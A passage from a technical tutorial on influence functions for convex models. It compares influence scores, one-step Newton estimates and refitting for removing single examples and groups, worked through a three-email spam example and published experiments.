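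The opposing part of these images is small, but it dominates because the other examples barely constrain the parameters in that direction. Koh and Liang describe the Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points to a removal. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) also concludes, for a broader class of models that minimise a sum of losses, that removing an example changes the fit most when its gradient lies along the flattest directions of the objective.

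### Ones and sevens

Koh and Liang tested whether the training error and the inverse Hessian are both necessary. They trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, chose a test image of a 7, and compared the full score of each training image with versions that left out one or both of these factors.

When the score omitted the training error, many images whose scores should have been close to zero appeared highly influential. The model already classified those images confidently, so they had little effect on its parameters, however closely they resembled the test image.

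Without the inverse Hessian, every training 7 appeared helpful and every training 1 harmful. This is unavoidable because pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images is never negative either, and only the labels can determine the score's sign. With the full score, many of the harmful images were 7s. One example is a 7 that the model treats as quite different from the test image. Including it in the training data makes the model less confident that the test image is a 7. Leaving out both factors reduces the score to a scaled dot product, which also matched the full score poorly. Other test images gave similar results.

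The comparison measured each shortcut against the full score, not against the effects of refitting, so it shows how far each one departs from the derivative. Some methods for large networks take these shortcuts. The simplest of the three methods that Sindlinger and colleagues tested on language models replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix. They also scale the gradients to unit length so that a few very large ones do not dominate the scores. In binary logistic regression, the gradient is the feature vector times the error, up to sign, so this scaling would remove the size of the training error from the score. For the three emails, every scaled score would be 1 or −1. Scaling removes less information in a language model, which chooses among thousands of possible next words, because the scaled gradients still carry information about which ones it got wrong.

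The same factors explain how well the score finds mislabelled examples. If the test example is the training example itself, the score is its self-influence, the predicted rise in its own loss when it is removed from the training set. For logistic regression, this is the squared error times xᵀH⁻¹x, and it is never negative. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) derives this form for the model without a penalty. Ranking by training loss gives the same order as ranking by error, so any difference between the loss and self-influence rankings comes from xᵀH⁻¹x. Among the three emails, this factor is misleading because it raises B's self-influence (0.161) slightly above C's (0.155), although C is the one that looks mislabelled and has by far the highest loss.

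The factor helped on real data. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of a random 10% of 4,147 training emails, fitted a spam filter, and simulated a person checking the emails in order of self-influence and correcting any wrong labels. Over 40 repetitions, the simulated person found the flipped labels with fewer checks this way than by checking in order of training loss or at random.

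## The exact score and the exact effect of removing one example

An exact score is computed as if the model kept changing at its initial rate while an example's weight fell to zero, but that rate can change along the way. For ridge linear regression, the predicted and actual changes in the parameters both have formulas, which differ by a single factor. The same factor explains much of the difference between the two in logistic regression, where finding the actual change requires refitting the model.

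### A closed form for ridge linear regression

Linear regression predicts a number, θ·x, and its loss on one example is half the squared error, (y − θ·x)²/2. With a ridge penalty, H is the sum of xxᵀ over the training examples plus λ times the identity matrix. The objective is quadratic, so H is the same at every θ. The gradient of one example's loss at θ̂ is (θ̂·x − y)x, which is a multiple of x.

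Deleting the example changes the Hessian to H − xxᵀ. The full gradient was zero at θ̂, so the gradient of what remains is −∇ℓ(θ̂), where ℓ is the deleted example's loss. One Newton step reaches the minimum of a quadratic function exactly, so refitting changes the parameters by

Δ = (H − xxᵀ)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ̂)

The influence formula predicts H⁻¹∇ℓ(θ̂), which uses the curvature from before the deletion. The Sherman–Morrison identity gives the inverse of a matrix after the subtraction of xxᵀ:

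(H − xxᵀ)⁻¹ = H⁻¹ + H⁻¹x xᵀH⁻¹ / (1 − h), with h = xᵀH⁻¹x

Multiplying both sides by x turns the right-hand side into H⁻¹x + H⁻¹x · h/(1 − h), which simplifies to H⁻¹x/(1 − h). Since ∇ℓ(θ̂) is a multiple of x,

Δ = H⁻¹∇ℓ(θ̂) / (1 − h)

The true change is the predicted change divided by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage. Leverage measures how much of the curvature along the example's direction comes from that example alone. If m = xᵀ(H − xxᵀ)⁻¹x, then h = m/(1 + m), so h lies between 0 and 1. At a leverage of 0.01, the predicted change is 1% smaller than the true change, and at 0.5 it is half the true change.

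The three emails show how large the gap can be. If we fit the emails' labels, +1 and −1, by ridge linear regression with λ = 1, the Hessian is 1 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 7 and θ̂ is 2/7. Without B, the spam message with two "prizes", the other two emails cancel and θ is 0, so the true change is −2/7, or −0.286. The influence formula gives −6/49, or −0.122. B's leverage is 4/7, and dividing −6/49 by 1 − 4/7 = 3/7 gives the true change, −2/7.

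The same algebra applies to partial removal. Removing a fraction ε of the example's weight changes the parameters by ε/(1 − εh) times the influence prediction. For small ε, the change is approximately linear, with the slope given by the influence formula, and it departs further from that line as ε approaches 1. At ε = 1 the factor is 1/(1 − h) = 1 + h + h² + …, and the influence score keeps only the first term.

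Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, trace the closed form to statistics papers from the 1970s. They argue that machine-learning researchers have overlooked it and wrongly treat influence estimates as accurate for linear models. In one example, the score ranks one data point first, but removing another point, which has the highest leverage, changes the test prediction most. They also analyse a regression in which only two points have label noise, with unequal leverage. For any such pair, some ratio between the two noise values makes the score pick the wrong point as the most influential. So even when scores correlate highly with removal effects, the top-ranked example may not be the one whose removal has the largest effect.

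If the measured quantity is a prediction, θ·x_test, its change is also exactly the score divided by 1 − h. If it is the squared-error loss on a test example, the exact change has an additional term, half the square of the change in the prediction. The score then has two sources of error, the missing division by 1 − h and the missing squared term, even though the model and the loss are simple.

### The Newton-step estimate for logistic regression

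The logistic loss is not quadratic, so its Hessian changes as θ moves, and no formula gives the refitted parameters. One Newton step on the reduced objective, starting from θ̂, is still a good estimate. The deleted example contributed p(1 − p)xxᵀ to the Hessian, which differs from the linear case only by the number in front. Sherman–Morrison therefore applies again, and the Newton-step estimate of the parameter change is

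H⁻¹∇ℓ(θ̂) / (1 − h), with h = p(1 − p) xᵀH⁻¹x

In linear regression, an example's leverage depends only on the features in the training set, but in logistic regression it also depends on the model's prediction for that example. An example that the model classifies with near certainty, rightly or wrongly, adds little curvature to the loss, which reduces its leverage.

The method goes back to Pregibon's *Logistic Regression Diagnostics* (1981), which aimed to find the observations that most affect a logistic fit. Pregibon wrote that with suitable software, such diagnostics are "essentially 'free for the asking'", because they reuse quantities from the original fit. According to Rubinstein and Hopkins, Pregibon also observed that the Newton step is remarkably accurate when a single example is removed. Koh and colleagues credit the same paper with noting that influence estimates tend to be too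 small.

Rahnama Rad and Maleki (2018), in *A scalable estimate of the out-of-sample prediction error*, derive the estimate for any smooth loss that depends on θ·x, with any smooth penalty. They want it for cross-validation, which requires each example's loss under a model trained without that example. Computing a separate Newton step for each example would naively take n matrix inversions, but with the identity, one factorisation of H is enough for all n examples. Softmax regression takes a little more work, because each example adds curvature in up to K − 1 directions and the leverage becomes a small matrix. *TRAK*, by Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), uses the binary formula as part of its method for scoring training examples in neural networks.

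A second Newton step recomputes the gradient and Hessian at the new parameters and updates them again. Repeating this refits the model from a good starting point. With a ridge penalty, the objective has only one minimum, and near it the steps converge as quickly as they did in the original fit. Far from the minimum, a full Newton step can overshoot, so a good implementation shortens any step that doesn't lower the objective.

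Computing a new Hessian at each step is slow if the program has to do this for thousands of deletions. A variant that needs less computation per step keeps the Hessian from θ̂, corrected for the deletion, and recomputes only the gradient. The program never has to factor another matrix, but the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor per step instead of squaring.

### Refitting the three emails

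For C, the legitimate message, the influence formula predicts a change in θ of 0.601/2.329 = 0.258. Subtracting C's own curvature of 0.240 from the denominator leaves 2.089, so the first Newton step is 0.601/2.089 = 0.288. The second step brings the total to 0.30504. The third brings it to 0.30511, within about 10⁻⁹ of the refitted value, and a fourth reaches the limit of double precision. If the Hessian were instead held fixed after the deletion, each step would cut the error by a factor of nearly nine.

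| Deleted email | Leverage | Predicted change in θ | One Newton step | Refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: spam, one "prize" | 0.103 | −0.171 | −0.191 | −0.186 |
| B: spam, two "prizes" | 0.365 | −0.263 | −0.413 | −0.410 |
| C: legitimate, one "prize" | 0.103 | 0.258 | 0.288 | 0.305 |

The influence formula underestimates all three changes. Koh and colleagues split such an error into two parts: the difference between the score and the Newton step, and the difference between the Newton step and refitting. The first part comes from leverage. In binary logistic regression it always has the same direction, because the Newton step divides the score by 1 − h, which can only enlarge the predicted change. For B, the first part accounts for nearly all of the error.

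The Newton step differs from refitting because the other examples' curvature changes as θ moves. The difference is zero for quadratic losses and can have either sign otherwise. Removing C raises θ, which makes the predictions for the two spam messages more confident and lowers the curvature from 2.089 to 1.844. The Newton step uses 2.089 throughout, so it stops short of the refitted θ. Removing A lowers θ towards zero, which raises the curvature to 2.198, so the step goes slightly too far.

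Statistics software commonly relies on one-step estimates of this kind. The statsmodels documentation page *Influence Measures for GLM Logit* warns that they are usually accurate for small changes but underestimate large ones. A and B show that this is only a tendency. In lecture notes on regression, Breheny says more cautiously that the approximation can be quite different from the true value when one point has a very large influence.

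The score for removing C is −0.103, and the actual change in test loss is −0.111. The score is only 7% too small in magnitude, although the predicted change in θ is 15% too small, because a second error partly offsets the error in θ. The test loss is convex and flattens out as θ rises, so a straight-line approximation overstates how much the loss falls. Following the initial slope over the true change in θ would give −0.122.

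For B the two errors add up instead, because the test loss gets steeper as θ falls. The estimated change in θ is 36% too small, and the score of 0.105 is 43% below the removal effect of 0.184. Dividing the score by 1 − h raises it to 0.165. Evaluating the test loss at the parameters after one Newton step gives 0.186, which is closer because it also accounts for the curvature of the test loss.

Because the test loss is convex, the influence score underestimates the effect of removing an example more reliably when the example is helpful than when it is harmful. When Koh and colleagues removed groups of examples, the predicted effects on test loss were consistently too small only when removal increased the loss.

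### Ten-class digits with 55,000 images

Koh and Liang compared scores with refits on their ten-class digit classifier. They chose a test image that the model misclassified and computed every training image's score for the loss on that test image. For each of the 500 training images with the largest absolute scores, they refitted the model without that image and recorded the change in test loss. The predicted and actual changes matched closely, and Koh and Liang report the same pattern for other test images.

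They computed the inverse-Hessian-vector product for these scores exactly with conjugate gradients, an iterative method that uses only products of the Hessian with vectors. They also tried a faster stochastic solver, which starts from the test gradient v and repeatedly replaces its estimate s with v + s − H_j s, where H_j is the Hessian of the loss on one randomly chosen training image. With the losses scaled so that the process converges, s settles around H⁻¹v. They averaged 10 runs of 5,000 iterations each, or 50,000 draws in total, which is fewer than the number of training images. The resulting scores also matched the refits. A single run was noisier but still identified the most influential images.

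Low leverage probably explains much of the agreement. Koh and Liang's penalty of 0.01 applies to the average loss, so λ is 550 when the loss is summed over all 55,000 images. One image adds at most half its squared length to the curvature in any direction. If an image's squared pixel values sum to 100, which is roughly typical for these digits, it adds at most 50, so its leverage is at most 50/600, or about 8%. The other 54,999 images, which this bound ignores, also add curvature, so the true leverage should be much lower.

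Koh and Liang selected the 500 images by their predicted effects, so the refits can show that large scores are accurate but would miss any image with a small score and a large removal effect. Such large errors are unlikely with leverages this low, but they could be common on a smaller data set.

### Two digits with 200 images

Beirami, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2017), in *On Optimal Generalizability in Parametric Learning*, tested the opposite situation. They fitted logistic regressions to 200 images of the digits 2 and 3 with 400 parameters, at seven strengths of ridge penalty. The measured quantity was each image's own loss after its removal from the training set, averaged over all 200 images. They obtained it by refitting and estimated it with one Newton step and with influence functions. Five of their seven penalties appear here, with λ on the scale of a summed objective:

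| λ | Loss before removal | After refitting | Newton-step estimate | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3333 | 0.0637 | 0.1077 | 0.1080 | 0.0906 |
| 1.6667 | 0.0468 | 0.1056 | 0.1059 | 0.0734 |
| 0.8333 | 0.0327 | 0.1085 | 0.1087 | 0.0559 |
| 0.2083 | 0.0139 | 0.1264 | 0.1258 | 0.0267 |
| 0.0521 | 0.0051 | 0.1549 | 0.1534 | 0.0106 |

With the strongest penalty, removing an image raises its loss by 0.044 on average, and the influence estimate accounts for 61% of that rise. With the weakest penalty, the true rise is 0.150 and the influence estimate accounts for 4% of it. The Newton step is within about 1% of the true rise in both cases.

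These errors lead to a bad choice of model. Refitting and the Newton step both give the lowest loss at λ = 1.6667. The influence estimate gives its lowest loss at λ = 0.0521, the weakest penalty tried, where the model overfits most. On new images, the model did best at λ = 0.8333.

Errors on single images can be even larger than these averages. Beirami and colleagues list the eight images with the highest training loss. One had a loss of 0.087, so the model gave its correct label a probability of 0.92. After a refit without that image, the loss on it was 8.55, and the model was almost certain of the wrong digit. The Newton step predicted a loss of 8.65, while the influence estimate was 0.22.

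The influence estimate could not have come close to the actual effect. Let q be the probability that the model gives to the correct label, and let h be the example's leverage. Removing an example lowers its own log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)). The influence formula predicts a fall of h/q, and the Newton step predicts h/q divided by 1 − h. Leverage is never more than 1, and q is 0.92 for this image, so the influence prediction could not exceed 1/0.92, or about 1.1. The actual fall was 10.9. The Newton-step estimate implies a leverage of about 0.91, so the Newton step multiplies the influence prediction by about 11. The model classified the image correctly mainly because the image was in its training set, and a derivative taken at that fit is a poor guide to what happens when the image is removed.

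Refitting is still the only way to be certain of the effect of removing an example, but it is slow even for models of modest size. When Beirami and colleagues tested a larger task, classifying 9,600 photographs as birds or cats, refitting took about 60 seconds per deleted example and the Newton step took about one second.

### When the score is close to the removal effect

The average leverage is at most the number of parameters, d, divided by the number of training examples, because the leverages sum to d minus λ times the sum of the diagonal entries of H⁻¹. For the three emails, the sum of the leverages is 1 − 1/2.329 = 0.571. For the hospital readmission model, with 127 features and 20,000 patients, the average leverage is at most 0.0064. The influence formula's prediction for a patient with that leverage is less than 1% below the Newton step.

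*Newfluence* (Zou, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) uses this sum to measure the effective complexity of a model. It simulates logistic regressions with twice as many features as examples and compares the scores with refits for 100 test examples. With λ = 0.01, the average leverage works out to 0.69. Kendall's tau between scores and removal effects was 0.88, so about 94% of pairs were in the right order. For Newton-step estimates, tau was 0.99 to 1.00. With λ = 10, the average leverage was about 0.05, and both methods ranked the examples perfectly.

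A tau of 0.88 is surprisingly high for scores that are typically less than a third of the true effects. The simulated features all came from the same Gaussian distribution, which probably kept the leverages similar, and if every score is too small by the same factor, the ranking does not change. Leverages can vary much more in real data. In the spam data that Koh and colleagues used, λ is about 4.1. Suppose the features are word counts, one email contains a word that no other email has, and the model gives that email a 50% probability of being spam. The email's leverage is at least 0.06 if the word occurs once and at least 0.86 if it occurs ten times.

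Theoretical results for large data sets are consistent with this. Beirami and colleagues proved that as n grows with the model held fixed, the effect of one deletion on the parameters shrinks like 1/n and the error of the Newton step shrinks like 1/n². Rubinstein and Hopkins derived how the errors depend on d for logistic regression with independent Gaussian features, when d is much smaller than √n. Up to logarithmic factors, the Newton step is off by about d/n² and differs from the influence estimate by about d√d/n². The parameter change itself is about √d/n, so the relative error is about d/n for the influence estimate (the same order as the average leverage) and only about √d/n for the Newton step. They describe this setting as a deliberately simple model, so the rates indicate how the errors scale but do not guarantee accuracy on a particular data set.

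Strong ridge regularisation lowers the leverages and keeps θ from moving far, which also limits how much the curvature of the remaining examples can change.

Low leverage does not make the estimates accurate if θ moves far, as when C is removed from the three emails with λ = 0.01. C's leverage is only 0.21, so the Newton step predicts a θ of 1.57, not much above the influence formula's 1.40 and far below the refitted 3.41. Neither estimate accounts for the curvature almost disappearing as θ rises. Further Newton steps give 2.34, 2.99 and 3.34 before reaching 3.41.

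## Removing groups of examples and models with many parameters

Many questions about training data concern a group of examples, such as the records from one clinic or the labels from one annotator. The usual estimate of a group's effect is the sum of its members' scores. Once the n scores are known, estimating the effect of any group takes only addition, and the k examples with the highest scores form the group of k with the largest predicted effect. But the actual effect of removing a group is not generally the sum of the effects of removing each example alone, and for a large group the estimate can be far too small.

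### Why the effects do not add up

Suppose someone deletes both spam messages, A and B, from the three-email example with λ = 1, which leaves only the legitimate message C.

| Estimate for deleting A and B | Change in θ |
|---|---|
| Sum of the two influence predictions | −0.434 |
| Sum of the changes from two separate refits | −0.596 |
| Sum of two separate Newton steps | −0.604 |
| One Newton step for the pair | −0.815 |
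| Refitting without both | −0.811 |

The influence predictions for A and B add up to about half the true change from deleting both. Even the exact effects of deleting each one alone add up to only three quarters of it. If we delete only A, B keeps θ above zero. If we delete only B, A balances C, so θ is zero. In each case the remaining spam message also adds curvature, which limits the change. Deleting both lowers the curvature from 2.329 to 1.240. A Newton step for the pair divides their combined gradient by 1.240, and the result is within 1% of the refit.

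In general, let g be the sum of the gradients of the examples in a group and H_W the sum of their Hessians. The two estimates of the parameter change are

influence: H⁻¹g  Newton step: (H − H_W)⁻¹g

The influence estimate is additive because it uses the same H for every group, but the Newton step is not because its matrix depends on which group is removed.

Duplicates are the clearest case. Koh and colleagues show that for k identical copies of an example, each with leverage h, the Newton step is the influence prediction divided by 1 − kh. Suppose a data set contains ten copies, each with leverage 0.09. Removing one copy changes the model about 10% more than its score predicts, but removing all ten changes it ten times as much as the sum of their scores predicts. Each copy has a small score because the other nine carry the same information.

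As with single examples, the curvature of the test loss adds a further error. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, keep the influence estimate of the parameter change and add the second-order term of the test loss. This term contains a contribution from every pair of examples in the group. For ridge logistic regression, the contribution of examples a and b is

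(p_a − y_a)(p_b − y_b) x_aᵀ M x_b, with M = H⁻¹ H_f H⁻¹

Here p is the predicted probability of the positive class, y is 1 or 0, and H_f is the Hessian of the test loss. The product of the first two factors is positive if the labels match and negative if they differ. Removing two similar examples with the same label therefore raises the test loss by more than the sum of their scores.

This correction leaves out the change in the training Hessian, which can matter more. For A and B, the scores for the loss on the test email add up to 0.173, and the correction increases that to 0.196. The loss actually rises by 0.405 when both are removed.

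Even the influence estimate is not additive when the measured quantity is the loss on the removed examples themselves, which Koh and colleagues call self-loss. The estimate is then gᵀH⁻¹g, which contains products of different examples' gradients, so it has to be computed separately for each group.

### Up to a quarter of the data removed

Koh and colleagues tried to make influence estimates as inaccurate as possible by deleting large groups of similar or influential examples. They used five data sets. Four were the hospital readmissions, spam emails, photographs of dogs and fish, and handwritten digits described earlier. The fifth had 24,177 examples with 328 features, and the task was to decide whether a sentence says that a particular chemical causes a particular disease. They used softmax regression for the digits and ridge logistic regression for the other four data sets.

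The groups contained between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. Koh and colleagues formed them in seven ways. For five of these, they made one group at each of 100 sizes:

- examples with nearly the same value of one randomly chosen feature;
- examples from one cluster in feature space;
- examples from one cluster of loss gradients;
- random examples from one class;
- random examples from the whole training set.

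The other two ways of forming groups were to select examples with large positive or large negative scores for a particular test example. With six test examples, half of them chosen for having the highest loss, this added 1,200 groups, for a total of 1,700 per data set, and each group required its own refit. The digits had slightly fewer groups because no digit makes up a quarter of the data.

The summed scores ranked the groups well. Spearman's rank correlation (1 for identical orderings) between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99 in every comparison, whether for the model's output on a test example, the loss on that example, or self-loss. The predicted sizes of the effects were much less accurate, with large absolute and relative errors. The predictions usually had the right sign but were too small, except for groups whose removal lowered the test loss.

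The hundredfold range of group sizes probably contributed to these correlations, since removing 25% of the data tends to have both a larger score and a larger effect than removing 0.25%. Koh and colleagues partly allowed for this when they selected groups by score. They drew many of the small groups from a broad pool of examples, so that small groups did not always have the highest average scores.

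They also tested groups that came from how the datasets were made. In the chemical and disease data, 28 hand-written rules had supplied the labels, and each rule's examples formed a group. The rank correlation between the summed scores and the effects measured by refitting was 1. A rule's influence increased with the number of examples it labelled, but not with its accuracy. In a set of 392,702 sentence pairs written by 380 crowdworkers, each worker's examples formed a group, and the correlation was 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre of the text.

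### Two sources of error

To explain these results, Koh and colleagues split the error in the way described earlier for single examples, with the Newton step as an intermediate point between the influence estimate and the refit. They show that the difference between the Newton step and the refit changes the measured quantity by at most

n k² C_f C_H C_ℓ² / (σ_min + λ)³

where k is the number of removed examples and σ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the summed loss, without the penalty. C_ℓ is the length of the longest gradient of any training example. C_H and C_f limit how fast one example's Hessian and the measured quantity can change with θ.

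The cube comes from three divisions by the curvature. The length of the Newton step is at most the group's gradient divided by the curvature. The gradient left over after the step grows with the square of that length, which accounts for two of the divisions. The third converts the leftover gradient into a distance from the new minimum. Halving σ_min + λ therefore makes the bound eight times as large.

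The proof assumes that the reduced objective has curvature of at least σ_min + λ at every θ. For logistic regression, the penalty guarantees only λ, because deleting examples and moving θ towards more confident predictions both lower the curvature. A strictly valid bound would have λ³ in the denominator, making it much looser when the penalty is small.

The Newton step was much more accurate in the experiments than the bound suggests. It was close to the refits on all four data sets where Koh and colleagues computed it, with the largest errors on the hospital data. Unlike the Newton step, the influence estimate uses a Hessian that still includes the deleted examples, and most of its error therefore came from this difference.

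That difference depends on how much of the curvature the group supplies. Suppose we rescale the parameters so that the total curvature is equal in all directions, and the group supplies a share s of it along one direction. The Newton step then moves 1/(1 − s) times as far along that direction as the influence estimate. For copies of a single example, only one direction matters, so the Newton step is longer than the influence estimate but points the same way. A group of different examples can supply 90% of the curvature in one direction and 10% in another. The Newton step then goes ten times as far as the influence estimate in the first direction but only 1.1 times as far in the second, so the two point in different directions.

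The stretch in any direction is at most 1 + σ_max/λ, where σ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian. A strong penalty λ keeps this bound close to 1, and the correlations in the experiments generally rose with λ. But at the penalties selected by cross-validation, λ was so much smaller than σ_max that the bound was too loose to explain the high correlations.

### Data on which the ranking fails

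Koh and colleagues constructed two data sets to show that the correlation is not guaranteed. Both compare influence estimates with Newton steps.

In one experiment, Koh and colleagues drew 60 examples from each of two overlapping Gaussian classes in 60 dimensions and fitted a logistic regression with λ = 0.001. From all possible pairs of examples, they selected the 120 whose influence estimate and Newton step differed most in direction. They then solved for a test example on which the two sets of predictions were nearly uncorrelated and, for some pairs, had opposite signs. This deliberately chosen worst case shows only that such groups exist.

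The other dataset needs no special choice of pairs. It has many copies of each of four distinct points, two on each axis of a plane, and every group consists of copies of one point. Koh and colleagues could move the points nearer to the origin or further away to make the Newton step much larger than the influence estimate on one axis and nearly equal to it on the other. This can reverse a ranking. Suppose one group has a summed score of 1 and supplies 90% of the curvature in its direction, while another has a score of 5 and supplies 10%. The second group has the higher influence estimate, but the Newton steps predict effects of 10 for the first and 5.6 for the second.

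### Rescaled influence functions

A Newton step for each group is more accurate, but it requires a new linear solve every time and gives up additivity. Rubinstein and Hopkins proposed a compromise in *Rescaled Influence Functions*. They compute the Newton step for each example as if it were the only one removed, then add the steps:

rescaled estimate = Σ H⁻¹∇ℓ_i(θ̂) / (1 − h_i)

The sum is over the removed examples, and h_i is the leverage of example i. Each term is fixed in advance, so the estimate is additive, and for logistic regression it takes little more time to compute than the ordinary estimate.

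The rescaling accounts for the curvature lost in each example's own direction when that example is removed, but it ignores the curvature lost by removing the rest of the group, so it corrects little of the error for duplicates. For the ten copies with a leverage of 0.09, it raises the estimate by only 10%, whereas the Newton step is ten times the original estimate. Rubinstein and Hopkins's error bound reflects this, because it grows with the square of the group size and with the largest overlap between any two examples. For these copies, the bound applies only to groups of up to five.

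They tested the method on six binary classification tasks. They represented the spam emails by word counts and all the other data by features from neural networks with fixed weights.

| Data set | Task | Features (d) | Training examples (n) | d/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-50 | Natural or artificial sound | 512 | 1,600 | 0.32 |
| CatDog | Cat or dog | 2,048 | 9,600 | 0.21 |
| AutoTruck | Car or truck | 2,048 | 9,600 | 0.21 |
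| DogFish | Dog or fish | 2,048 | 1,800 | 1.14 |
| Enron | Spam or legitimate email | 3,294 | 4,137 | 0.80 |
| IMDB | Positive or negative film review | 512 | 40,000 | 0.01 |

On the first five, they removed between 0.1% and 5% of the data, choosing groups in much the same ways as Koh and colleagues. The rescaled estimates were close to the refits in nearly every case and usually agreed with the group's Newton step. The ordinary estimates were typically too small. The sound recordings were an exception, because the rescaled estimates had visible errors there too. These groups were much smaller than the quarter of the data that Koh and colleagues removed, so the results give little evidence of how well the rescaling works on groups that large.

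Rubinstein and Hopkins varied n/d by fitting the model to random subsets of the film reviews that differed in size. With many more reviews than features, the two estimates were about equally accurate. As the number of reviews fell, the ordinary estimate lost accuracy much faster than the rescaled one, which still had noticeable errors on the smallest subsets. On the dog and fish photographs, the ordinary estimate was accurate only with a strong penalty, while the rescaled one was accurate at every λ they tried.

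In another test, Rubinstein and Hopkins took a test image from the car and truck task, added it to the training set with the wrong label, and refitted the model. They then estimated how much removing the image would change the model's output for that same image. Over many such images, the ordinary estimates were much too small and the rescaled ones were close to the truth. When only one example is removed, the rescaled estimate is the Newton step. This matters for finding bad data because an image that the model has largely memorised can have a large effect despite a low influence score. Rubinstein and Hopkins do not expect the method to stop an attacker who designs poisoned data to evade it.

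### Bounds that need only local curvature

When the penalty is chosen to give the best predictions, bounds with λ³ in the denominator also tend to weaken as the training set grows, although the actual error shrinks. Rubinstein and Hopkins note in their later paper that this penalty, expressed per training example, typically shrinks like d/n. The older bounds then grow like k²n/d², even under favourable assumptions.

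Their own theorem concerns only the region around the Newton estimate. It requires the reduced objective to be strongly convex within some radius of that estimate, and its Hessian to change little along the step from θ̂. The second condition limits the gradient left over at the end of the step. In every direction from the estimate, the curvature adds an uphill slope that grows with distance. Beyond a certain distance, this slope outweighs the leftover gradient, so the objective must have a minimum within that distance, which the theorem requires to be smaller than the radius. A strongly convex objective has only one minimum, so this minimum is the refitted model.

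In the email example, the Newton step after removing A and B ends at θ = −0.4055, where the remaining slope is −0.0055. The curvature within 0.1 of that point is at least 1.2, so the new minimum is at most 0.0055/1.2 = 0.0046 away. The actual distance is 0.0045.

Rubinstein and Hopkins's scaling laws for logistic regression with independent Gaussian features, given earlier for a single deletion, also cover groups. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the distances between the parameter estimates are:

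| Distance | Random group of k | Worst group of k |
|---|---|---|
| Newton step to refit | kd/n² | (kd + k²)/n² |
| Newton step to influence estimate | (k^1.5 d^0.5 + k^0.5 d^1.5)/n² | (k² + k^0.5 d^1.5)/n² |

With n = 10,000, d = 50 and k = 2, the Newton step for a random pair is off by about 100/10⁸ = 10⁻⁶. The influence estimate differs from the Newton step by about (20 + 500)/10⁸, or 5 × 10⁻⁶. Removing the pair changes the parameters by roughly √(kd)/n = 10⁻³, so the two errors are about 0.1% and 0.5% of the change.

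These results hold only when k and d are both well below √n. Here √n is 100, so k = 2 is well below it, but d = 50 is borderline. Rubinstein and Hopkins conjecture that the scaling for random groups holds until k or d is a constant fraction of n.

For random groups, the relative error of the influence estimate is about (k + d)/n, which we get by dividing the second row by the size of the parameter change. The d/n term is the error already present for a single example. The k/n term is the fraction of the data removed, and removing that data lowers the curvature in every direction. For the worst groups, the Newton step has a clear advantage only when k is much smaller than d. Once k exceeds d, both distances scale as k²/n².

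Rescaled influence functions correct for the d/n term but not for k/n. Rubinstein and Hopkins therefore suggest also multiplying the rescaled estimate by n/(n − k). For random groups, they proved that this estimate differs from the Newton step by at most about kd/n², the same order as the Newton step's own error. They tested it on 65,536 simulated examples with 512 features and on the film reviews. In both cases, the doubly rescaled estimate and the Newton step were much more accurate than the other two estimates, especially for large groups. In the simulation, d was twice √n, so the pattern extended beyond the range covered by the proof.

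The additional factor assumes that nearly all the curvature comes from the training examples, but the curvature from a ridge penalty does not shrink when examples are removed. In the three-email example, the penalty supplies 43% of the curvature. The factor for deleting two of the three emails is 3, and the doubly rescaled change is −1.81, more than twice the true change of −0.811.

### Ranking and magnitude

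As with single examples, summed scores rank groups correctly if the scores are all too small by about the same factor. Rubinstein and Hopkins suggest that this explains the high correlations Koh and colleagues found, since examples in many data sets have similar leverages. Large random groups also meet this condition. A random quarter of the data accounts for about a quarter of the loss curvature in every direction, so with a weak penalty its summed score is too small by a factor of about 4/3, whichever examples it contains.

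In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) removed random groups of 30% of the examples from the dog and fish data. As the reference, they used the solution to a related optimisation problem that penalises departures from the original model, instead of an ordinary refit. Summed scores ranked the groups accurately but predicted the sizes of the effects less reliably. Multiplying each sum by a single factor, computed from the curvature of the removed examples, raised the median R², which also penalises errors in size, to 0.891. Splitting each group into two clusters and adjusting each cluster's contribution separately raised it to 0.945.

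Rankings are less reliable when the groups differ in kind. On the cat and dog photographs, Rubinstein and Hopkins found that the relation between summed scores and removal effects depended on how they chose the group. When they pooled the groups, a higher score did not consistently mean a larger effect, although the rescaled estimates remained accurate. Heo and colleagues formed groups of similar examples for six combinations of data set and model, including logistic regression and small neural networks. The rank correlation between summed scores and the effects measured by refitting ranged from strong on handwritten digits to almost zero on the hardest combinations. Their second-order term raised the correlation in all six cases, by as much as 0.67.

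For convex models, summed scores are reasonable for ranking groups formed by the same method, particularly random ones. They are risky for comparing a tight cluster of near-duplicates with a scattered group, because the cluster's score may be too small by a much larger factor. Their magnitudes are reliable only if each group supplies a small share of the curvature in every direction that affects the measured quantity. For random groups, this means (k + d)/n is small or the penalty is strong.

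When those conditions fail, a Newton step for the whole group usually estimates the magnitude much better. But if θ moves far enough to change the remaining curvature substantially, as it does when C is removed at λ = 0.01, the Newton step fails too and only a refit is reliable.

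## Testing approximate methods against exact answers

All the estimates so far use the true Hessian. Methods for large networks replace the inverse-Hessian-vector product with an approximation that takes less compute, and a convex model allows two checks on that approximation. A score test compares the method's scores with the exact scores. Any difference comes from the approximation, and Bae and colleagues call it solver error. A removal test compares the method's scores with the effects of deleting examples and refitting. This shows how well the scores predict those effects, but it mixes solver error with the error from using a derivative to estimate the effect of a deletion.

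A method can do badly on one test and well on the other. For B, the spam message with two "prizes", dividing the exact score by 1 − h raises it from 0.105 to 0.165. The adjusted score is far from the exact score, but it predicts the removal effect, 0.184, much better than the exact score does.

### Correlation and size

Most papers report agreement as a correlation. Pearson's correlation is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, while Spearman's depends only on the order. Multiplying every score by ten changes neither. Suppose a method ignores the Hessian and simply multiplies the two gradients, which for the three emails means using a curvature of 1 instead of 2.329:

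| Email | Exact score | Score without the Hessian | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.068 | 0.159 | 0.078 |
| B | 0.105 | 0.244 | 0.184 |
| C | −0.103 | −0.240 | −0.111 |

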